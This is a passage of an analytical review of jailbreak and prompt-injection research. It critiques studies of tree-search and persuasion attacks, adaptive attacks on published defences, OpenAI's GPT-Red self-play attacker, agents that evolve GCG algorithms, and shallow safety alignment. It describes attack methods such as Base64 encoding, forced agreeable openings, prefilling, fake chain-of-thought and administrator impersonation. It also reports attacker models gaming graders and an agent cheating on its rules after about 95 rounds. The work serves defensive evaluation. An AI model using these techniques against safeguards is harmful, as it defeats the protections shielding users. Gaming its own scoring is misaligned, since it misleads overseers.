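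| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Iterative rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not completed |
| Static disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

Static disguises barely work on the two models Franco tried them on, but the table makes them look somewhat weaker than they are because its rows count different things. An "attempt" in the tree-search row is a whole search of up to about two dozen prompts for one goal, while in the bottom row it is a single disguised prompt, and each goal received six of them. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all belong to different goals, an attacker who tried all six disguises would have succeeded on 1.0% of the goals. The tree search's 8.52% is about eight times that rate, compared with about fifty times the rate shown in the table.

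Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is "no longer a viable attack against frontier models". He tested six well-known disguises, each in a fixed form, on two models. The results are good evidence that a model that resists a public list of old tricks may still fail against an attacker that rewrites its prompts. Attackers that invent new disguises, or combine old ones in response to refusals, require a separate test.

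The persuasion row is the most surprising. The attack almost never worked against Fable 5, but a single rewritten prompt did nearly as well as a tree search against Fable 5.1, so an attacker could get most of the effect with far less work.

Most of the successes Franco found came in the first one or two rounds, and he infers that further computation helps an attacker little. I would expect some of this pattern with any attack, because attempts at the easy goals succeed first and only the harder goals remain for later rounds.

 

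Three rounds of tree search are also too few to show what a patient attacker could do.

Franco also argues that with millions of conversations a day, rates like these mean the models steadily produce harmful output. But the rates were measured on goals that an uncensored attacker model was pursuing. Most conversations involve no attack, so the number of harmful replies depends on how many people attack and how often, which the study didn't measure.

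### Replies that came back empty

Many attempts drew no text from the target. An empty reply can't be judged harmful, so attacks on a model that often returns nothing will have a low success rate, even if the replies it does give are often harmful. Franco therefore also gives the success rate among attempts that drew text.

If a is the share of attempts that drew text and s is the ordinary success rate, the rate among answered attempts is s / a. The report gives a only for tree search and persuasion together: 91.0% for Opus 4.8, 56.1% for Fable 5 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Dividing the ordinary rates by these figures gives the wrong results. For tree search on Opus 4.8, 8.52 / 0.910 is 9.4%, while Franco reports 10.13%. The reason is that the models answered the two attacks at different rates. Working backwards from the published results gives the missing shares:

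| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts answered (calculated) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: success among answered | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion: attempts answered (calculated) | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: success among answered | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

For each model, the two calculated shares average out to the published figure, which confirms the definition.

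Tree search works almost equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 when only answered attempts are counted. Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes almost entirely from its empty replies. The models still differ under persuasion attacks, where Fable 5.1 fails about 14 times as often as Fable 5.

Franco calls the first effect a difference in refusal rates, but a written refusal counts as an answer here. An empty reply might come from the model itself, a filter blocking the answer, or a technical fault. If a filter was responsible, Fable 5's lower rate reflects the filter more than the model's safety training, and the advantage would disappear if someone ran the model without the filter.

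The conditional rates also don't compare the models on the same prompts. Franco writes of "prompts they all answered", but the calculation shows that each rate uses the prompts that particular model answered. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most dangerous requests, its rate covers milder requests than Opus 4.8's does. The ordinary rate is a better measure of how often an attacker gets harmful text, because an empty reply doesn't help the attacker. Empty replies don't help ordinary users either, but the study can't show how often harmless questions get them, because all its goals were harmful.

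### Which goals succeeded on which model

Success rates differ widely between categories, which the totals don't show. The next table adds up the successes of tree search and persuasion, which each made one attempt at every goal. The numbers of goals are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Goals | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
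| Hate speech, insults, discrimination | 990 | 108 | 87 | 249 |
| Privacy | 500 | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Physical harm, self-harm, drugs | 880 | 73 | 37 | 142 |
| Fraud and other crime | 1,020 | 167 | 35 | 275 |
| Cybersecurity | 730 | 134 | 4 | 17 |
| Disinformation and politics | 540 | 37 | 41 | 77 |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 540 | 59 | 32 | 102 |
| Intellectual property | 300 | 13 | 3 | 31 |
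| Medical, legal and financial advice, manipulation | 1,590 | 120 | 104 | 303 |
| Child safety | 750 | 161 | 77 | 75 |

Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety, where tree search succeeded on 18.6% of the goals, and it was the only one of the three with a serious weakness in cybersecurity. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every category except disinformation and politics. Fable 5.1's largest problem was fraud and other crime, where persuasion succeeded on 15.7% of the goals and tree search on 11.3%.

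Franco presents child safety as an exception to Fable 5.1's decline. Tree search's success rate in that category fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which he takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successful persuasion attacks there rose from 1 to 34. The two attacks together succeeded 77 times on Fable 5 and 75 times on Fable 5.1, so an attacker who could use both would have found the newer model little harder to attack.

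The categories also differ greatly in severity. The largest, with a fifth of all goals, includes medical and financial advice and users' over-reliance on the model, and it accounted for 24% of the successes against Fable 5.1. Poor investment advice counts as much as help with ransomware or with grooming a child. Cybersecurity and child safety account for 295 of the 902 successes against Opus 4.8, but only 92 of the 1,282 against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer to someone concerned mainly with those two categories, despite its higher total, while Opus 4.8 looks safer to someone concerned with physical harm. Goals also vary within a category, and the physical-harm group includes both human trafficking and environmental damage.

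### Whether the newer model really got worse

On these figures, Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5. The success rate for tree search and persuasion together rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. This would matter because a company that tested Fable 5 might reasonably assume that a minor update was at least as safe.

However, the comparison has a serious flaw, because Franco didn't use the same attacker model on all three targets. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a modified Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, and Fable 5.1 with a newer model, a modified Qwen3.8 with 27 billion. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target hadn't changed. Franco acknowledges this and gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole difference.

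He expects a better attacker to help about equally with every attack, yet he reports that persuasion improved enormously and tree search, among answered attempts, by "exactly zero". His own results contradict the tree search claim, since its success rate among answered attempts rose from 9.74% to 12.07%. His expectation is also doubtful, because persuasion depends on a single prompt, so the attacker's writing skill could matter a great deal, while a tree search can make up for mediocre prompts by trying more of them.

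He next argues that a stronger attacker can't make a target safer, yet tree search became less successful on child safety. This suggests that something other than the attacker's strength changed. But the tree search against Fable 5.1 was the only campaign in which the attacker model also served as the first-stage scorer. If it missed more harmful replies than the usual scorer would have, the panel never saw them, and that could explain part of the apparent improvement. The increase in persuasion successes on child safety doesn't have this problem.

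Franco also points out that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same line of models. This is somewhat reassuring, but newer models often outperform older ones of the same size.

The newer attacker writes somewhat better, but that seems too small a change to explain an eighteenfold rise in successful persuasion, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5. Franco defends only the direction of the change, not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much easier Fable 5.1 is to persuade, but he hasn't done that. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because the attacker, scorer and judges were the same for both.

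The iterative-rewriting results are too incomplete to help. A routing bug stopped the campaign against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, the one against Opus 4.8 covered 38, and Franco gave up on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. He also didn't simulate the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a model in a real product. Since all three models come from Anthropic, the study can't show how other companies' models would fare under the same attacks.

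### Programs and human experts on the same model

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, compared an automated program with human experts on the same model, which they call GPT-OSS-20B. The program uses GPT-4 to write test prompts, mutates the successful ones and scores the replies by keywords, similarity to known failures and signs such as unusual hedging. It found 47 distinct vulnerabilities, each confirmed by two experts, while the human testers found 12. The paper's main result is this discovery rate, 3.9 times that of manual testing.

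The human baseline is stronger than the five-minute sessions that Hong and colleagues ran. Three AI safety experts, each with more than five years' experience, followed a set procedure in eight-hour sessions. The comparison between the program and the experts is still far from equal. The reported rates, 5.9 vulnerabilities an hour for the program and 1.5 for the experts, are the totals divided by eight hours, so the two sides had equal time but not equal numbers of queries. Wei and colleagues put the program's speed at 120 complete tests a minute, which would be 57,600 in eight hours. Three people who each sent a prompt every minute would send 1,440 in that time. On those assumptions, the program needed 40 times as many prompts to find 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities.

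A simple baseline that filled in known attack templates found 18 vulnerabilities, also more than the experts. This suggests that the count depends more on volume than on skill. Eight of the experts' 12 finds (67%) were high severity, compared with 21 of the program's 47 (45%). The program still found more high-severity vulnerabilities in total, which is what a developer with a fixed deadline would care about. But the result doesn't show that its prompts were better than a person's, or that experts with a script to send variations of their own ideas would have done worse.

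Most of these vulnerabilities aren't jailbreaks in the sense of Franco's study. The categories include "deceptive alignment", meaning the model hints at hidden goals, and "reward hacking", meaning it aims at the scoring criteria instead of doing the task. In one printed example, the prompt tells the model that nobody is watching and asks for its real thoughts about human oversight, and the model responds with a confession of resentment. It may have been playing the part the question offered. In another, the model "leaks" training data that Wei and colleagues themselves describe as fabricated.

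Wei and colleagues' numbers are also open to doubt. They describe their target, gpt-oss-20b, as "hypothetical", but OpenAI released a real model by that name in August 2025, so it is unclear what they tested. They also claim that the program saves 3.9 expert hours per vulnerability. By their own count, three experts found 12 vulnerabilities in eight hours, which is two hours of one person's work per vulnerability, so the program could save at most two hours on each.

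## Attackers that are trained against the model or adapt to its defences

Franco's static disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so a developer who had tried nothing else might have called both models secure. Tree search did far better against both. The same can happen with any defence. A test on a fixed list of attacks gives the highest success rate on that list. An attacker can use the same list and also search for other attacks, so the relevant figure is the highest success rate among all the attacks they have the time and money to find. That figure can't be lower than the tested one, and it may be far higher.

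Published lists of attacks are also an unusually easy test, because developers know the attacks when they design a defence and often train on them. The model may then learn to recognise features of those attacks, such as a stock phrase telling it to disregard its earlier instructions, and still obey an attacker who uses different wording.

### Twelve published defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the kinds of attack that seemed most likely to break each defence.

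All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes a text, the defended model responds, a score records how close the attempt came, and the next proposals build on the best ones so far. The team used four versions:

- The gradient attack is GCG, which uses the model's weights to choose replacement tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models and used it on only one defence.
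- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, reads the reply and the score, and tries again for up to five rounds. The team ran 32 of these sessions for each target, and training then adjusted the attacker's weights to favour what had scored well.
- The search attack leaves the weights alone. It keeps a pool of promising texts, has a language model rewrite a few of them at each step, and adds the best new versions to the pool.
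- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | over 95% |
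| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Search | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
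| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the same agent | Search | 76% |

For comparison, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign on the same benchmark rose from 2% to 96%. The figure for Data Sentinel differs slightly from the others because it measures how accurately the target performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

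The MELON experiment separates the effect of an attacker's persistence from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs an agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably contains an injection. The search had no information about this design and still reached a 76% success rate, because some of the texts it tried happened to work only in the run with the user's request. When the team gave it a description of the defence, it soon wrote injections that had no effect if the agent was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

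These figures don't show how much effort it takes to break the defences. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken at all. Their search could also use the filters' confidence scores, which a real outsider might not see. As they note, a filter that stops everyone except a determined attacker is still worth having. The defences weren't all tested on the same benchmark, so the table can't be used to rank all 12.

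The judge problem from the Llama 2 experiment came up again in the attack on StruQ. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which mostly exploits language models' tendency to echo. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%, where a single success by any contestant was enough for a scenario to count. Even so, a developer who relied on the search alone would have found no failure in nearly a third of those scenarios, although a person could find one in each.

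According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks fails for chatbots for the same reason it failed for image classifiers a decade ago. Adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks on the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The HarmBench model trained against constantly updated GCG attacks fits this pattern, since its robustness improved most against GCG. OpenAI has since tried the same idea with a language model as the attacker and far more computing power.

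### The self-play loop behind GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly by prompt injection. The model started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

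The method is self-play, in which the attacker and the target models (here called defenders) learn at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task and one of the defenders. OpenAI made most of the tasks by converting ordinary training exercises, such as searching the web, reading email or fixing code.
2. It picks an insertion point and a goal for the attacker. The insertion point is usually the result of one tool call, such as a web page that the defender is about to read. The goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outside address or delete a directory.
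3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, revises the draft and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.
4. Automated checks reject the attack, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules of the exercise.
5. The system inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from there. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
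6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Two of these steps keep the attacker and the defender from winning too easily. Without the validity check, the attacker could change things that no outsider controls, such as the format of the search tool. A defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to stop work whenever it met an unfamiliar document, which would keep it safe from injections but make it useless as an assistant.

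Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its drafts, as in step 3, did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially with many queries. GPT-Red also writes programs to test dozens of variants at once. It often has access to the probabilities the defender gave to each token, which most outsiders would not have.

In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so it had not just forgotten old strategies while learning new ones. Defenders trained against attackers that did not learn improved more slowly and ended up less robust, even when the fixed attacker could revise its drafts. This comparison is the most direct evidence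 that self-play itself helps, though it comes from direct injections, in which the attacker's text arrives as a chat message that conflicts with the developer's instructions.

### Why many defenders keep the attacks varied

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker had converged on the word "invisible". Hong and colleagues had addressed this problem by rewarding the attacker for novelty. OpenAI's main remedy was to add more defenders.

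Suppose attack A works 90% of the time on one defender and never on a second, while attack B does the reverse. An attacker that meets both defenders equally often and always uses A succeeds 45% of the time. One that first finds out which defender it is facing, and then picks the right attack, succeeds 90% of the time. The ordinary reward for success therefore favours knowing both attacks. This works only while no single attack beats all the defenders, so the team included models robust to different kinds of attack.

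To check the result, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each on the other eight. Many worked less well on those, so the attacker had evidently tailored them to particular defenders. The other evidence that the attacks vary comes from reading them. The method is also limited because the attacker has no reason to look for kinds of attack that it doesn't need against any of the defenders.

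Prompt injection has an advantage over toxicity for training because a program can often check whether an agent sent a file or ran a command. The check can still go wrong. In one exercise, the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities, and these cases are similar to Llama 2's remarks about cats.

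### GPT-Red against people and earlier models

GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. Early in training it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looks like the defender's private reasoning, including an invented policy, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. This "fake chain-of-thought" attack worked on many models.

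To compare GPT-Red with people, the team used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025, which GPT-Red had not trained on. They replaced the contestants' attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red's lead therefore comes partly from testing its drafts and partly from its training.

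Nasr and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that people beat the search. But they gave the contestants credit for a scenario if any one of them broke it, while Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates. One successful attack among many failures therefore counts fully in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second. GPT-Red also received its scenarios, insertion points and goals ready-made, and Wallace and colleagues say people may still find situations or whole classes of attack that it misses.

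Two smaller tests used systems closer to real products. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The successful attack used fabricated information to pose as an administrator. In the second, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding more attacks.

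### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, as it had done for several earlier models with attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors. Wallace and colleagues report most results as robustness, the share of attacks the model resists. The table converts these to failure rates. The rate for direct injections comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

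| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human injections from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence because contestants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The fake chain-of-thought attacks are also a fixed collection, but the improvement is large, since 94.8% of them had worked on GPT-5.1.

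In the third row, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so the test was adaptive. Success rates fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, to a final rate of about 3.8% according to The Decoder. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 18 attempts would have an even chance of producing at least one success. But the successes may cluster in a few weak scenarios, which would make the others safer than this calculation suggests. The fall from 84% on GPT-5.1 is hard to interpret exactly, because The Decoder describes the 84% as a share of scenarios, while the paper averages the later rate over attempts. Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse than GPT-Red, because the exercise left out the further safeguards of a real product.

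The last row is the hardest test of whether the training generalises. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a pool of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from every domain, such as web search, and the whole agentic coding domain. By the end of training, GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% on the hardest of these sets to 89% on the easiest. Labelling mistakes account for some of the failures, but the model may still have been following nearly half of the attacks on the hardest set.

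A model can also resist injections by becoming overly cautious about everything, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found no change in GPT-5.6's general capabilities or in how often it refused legitimate requests. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 had a sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best model from four months earlier. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and nobody else can repeat them with the same attacker because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

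They also provide little information about jailbreaks. GPT-Red's training included conversations that try to draw out forbidden help, but Wallace and colleagues say that it was trained less on these, on attacks spread over several turns, and on attacks through images. OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks separately. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, mentions an automated search that took over 700,000 GPU hours.

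GPT-Red has found a new type of prompt injection, which OpenAI disclosed in September (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulated environments, agents that read the injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this type of injection too.

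### Agents that invent the attack algorithm

GPT-Red adapts the text of an attack but keeps the same search method. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improve the search method. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool, received a library of more than 30 published GCG-type algorithms, along with their results. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, programmed a new variant, ran it within a fixed computing budget and used the outcome to plan the next one.

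Each algorithm tries to find a short string of tokens x that makes a model produce a chosen output t₁, …, t_T. It does this by minimising

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | context with x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

which is small when the model gives every token of the chosen output a high probability. This gives the agents a precise number to improve, with no judge involved until the final test.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reads messages and labels them safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithm on a single harmful query, and the researchers then tested the result on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm got 19 of the 40 past the filter. The best algorithms from two independent runs got 30 and 32.

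The second target was Meta SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Here the agents developed their algorithms by forcing three small, unrelated models to output random tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning. Success only meant making the model print one particular word, which is much easier to define than a harmful action. The algorithm carried over to the new model, but it had to search for new attack strings using Meta SecAlign's own weights.

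That requirement limits the danger, because an outsider can't run these algorithms directly on GPT-5.6 or Claude, whose weights are secret. The agents also invented little. Most of their gains came from combining published methods and adjusting the settings, and an agent that started with only GCG did far worse. After about 95 rounds in one run, the agent began to cheat, for instance by using longer strings than the rules allowed. This improved its training score but not its results on the held-out queries.

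The important change for defenders is that serious tests are now easier to run. Designing an attack for a particular defence used to take an expert, which is one reason so many papers relied on fixed lists. *Claudini* argues that a defence should survive an automated attempt of this kind before anyone believes claims about its robustness. That seems a reasonable minimum for defences whose weights are available, though the contest results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that human attackers should try as well.

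### Similar training outside OpenAI

Other groups have trained attackers and defenders on a smaller scale, using publicly available models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into an attacker that takes its goal as a plain description. They tested it on goals it had not seen in training, including types of failure that content filters rarely cover. Separate detectors scored the test, so the attacker could not succeed just by exploiting mistakes made by the judge that had supplied its rewards. It still did better than Qwen3-8B had before this training. The result supports OpenAI's claim that attack skills can generalise, and it comes from an attacker that outsiders could build.

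Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn in *TriPlay-RL*. Like OpenAI, they used several targets to keep the attacks varied, and they added a penalty for similar attacks based on the novelty terms of Hong and colleagues. The largest attacker's success rate against the original Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. The largest defender's failure rate on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in its reasoning ability. They report the defender's safety only on this and three other fixed benchmarks, so the results show that it learned something useful from the attacks, but not how well it would resist an attacker trained against its final version.

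*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. In each round, three kinds of automated attack probe the current model for failures. An automated researcher then tries different ways of training on the successful attacks, first in small trials and then at full scale. The new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, has kept its ability to follow instructions, and does not refuse many more harmless requests.

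The team applied this to four models and then attacked them with X-Teaming, which was not used in training. X-Teaming plans a jailbreak over several turns and adapts to the replies. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, so the training carried over to a different kind of adaptive attack. After training, the rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 43%.

Zheng and colleagues also ran X-Teaming on several leading commercial and open models. The attack succeeded 56.69% of the time even against the most resistant, GPT-5.6-Luna, a sibling of the GPT-5.6 Sol model in OpenAI's announcement. Someone who had seen only the 0.05% figure for GPT-Red's direct injections could easily have expected a much lower rate, although the two models may differ in their training and a jailbreak is a different failure from an injection. The result fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-Red has had less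 training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns.

Retraining therefore reduces the failures that an attacker finds, and it can also help against attacks the model was not trained on. The remaining failure rate applies to a particular attacker at a particular time. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the exercise that gave a rate below 4%, GPT-Red could revise its drafts, but its weights had not been updated against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers against the improved models. Until they report how such an attacker does against GPT-5.6, that rate is best read as a lower bound on what an equally well-equipped opponent could achieve with the same access.

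## Experiments on why some failures survive safety training

Success rates alone can't explain why GPT-5.6 resists most injections while a sibling model complies with many jailbreaks. Explaining the difference requires experiments that change one thing, such as the wording of a request or the training data, and keep the rest fixed. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their explanations may not hold for newer models.

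### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why some failures survive safety training, and much of the later work starts from them. The first, "competing objectives", is that a chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can put these goals in conflict. The second, "mismatched generalisation", is that a model learns many abilities from its initial training text that the much smaller set of safety examples doesn't cover, so it may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

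*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested for competing objectives with a prompt that told GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. Training rewards a model for following a harmless-looking instruction like this, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after an agreement. The prompt worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. When the required opening was only "Hello!", it worked on 2. Another prompt banned apologies, disclaimers and the usual vocabulary of refusal, and it worked on 8 requests. With the rules reversed, it worked on none. The specific instructions therefore mattered, although the counts are small. Claude v1.3 refused every request with either opening.

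To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues used Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random characters. GPT-4 complied with 11 of the 32 requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but with only 3 when the request alone was encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the request, which kept it safe. The two explanations overlap. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of a reply influence whether the model refuses, and that encoding the reply interferes with this, much as forcing the model to begin by agreeing does.

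For both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. On 317 further requests, the best three attacks together succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. Claude resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on them, and it also refused a harmless request in that format. Combinations of other tricks still worked on it.

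Wei and colleagues conclude that more data and larger models won't solve either problem. RLHF penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as, so the training objective includes a tension between safety and plausible continuation. Each new ability also gives attackers another way to hide a request.

The particular tricks have become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreaks against 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones. Franco's static disguises had nearly stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though persuasion worked well on Fable 5.1. The link between ability and vulnerability has held up better. In the *JailMeter* tests, larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than small ones, because the small ones lost track of complicated instructions.

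The evidence on languages is less consistent. In 2023, researchers reported a 79% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into languages with little training data. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three newer models on English and Hausa versions of the same harmful requests, with native speakers writing the Hausa. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of the English prompts and 30.8% of the Hausa ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), and Gemini 3 Pro barely differed between the two. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more when it is uncertain. An unfamiliar language can therefore make a model more cautious, which mismatched generalisation alone would not predict.

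Both explanations remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as "insufficiently understood". One obstacle is that outsiders can't see which safety examples GPT-4 or Claude was trained on, so they can only guess which inputs the training missed.

### Safety training that acts on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training takes effect. They collected 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. For every position k in an answer, they gave the request x and the answer's earlier tokens to a safety-trained model and to the original model without that training. They then compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

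KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the difference between the safety-trained and original models' predictions was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model therefore continues it much as the original model would.

Such a model can still do well on a safety test. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the team started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Learning to write that opening is nearly enough to look safe. In symbols, the probability of a harmful answer h is

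π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

and training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. Neither stage of safety training puts much pressure on the second factor. Annotators don't write answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then turn into a refusal. In RLHF the reward model scores answers that the chatbot itself wrote, and those already open with a refusal.

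In prefilling, an attacker bypasses the refusal by writing the start of the reply, as anyone can with an open model. Llama 2's chat model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time after 40. Shallow training also helps explain why GCG works, since GCG usually searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. Shallow training may be why Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 by repeating plain requests, since one of many random samples may begin without a refusal.

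Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on 256 "recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request and a refusal, and half the time the refusal comes after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general behaviour.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
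| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The recovery examples contained neither GCG strings nor unusual sampling settings, so the improvement in the last two rows is good evidence that shallow training contributed to those failures too. Shallow training can't be the whole cause, because GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests. Someone who could retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

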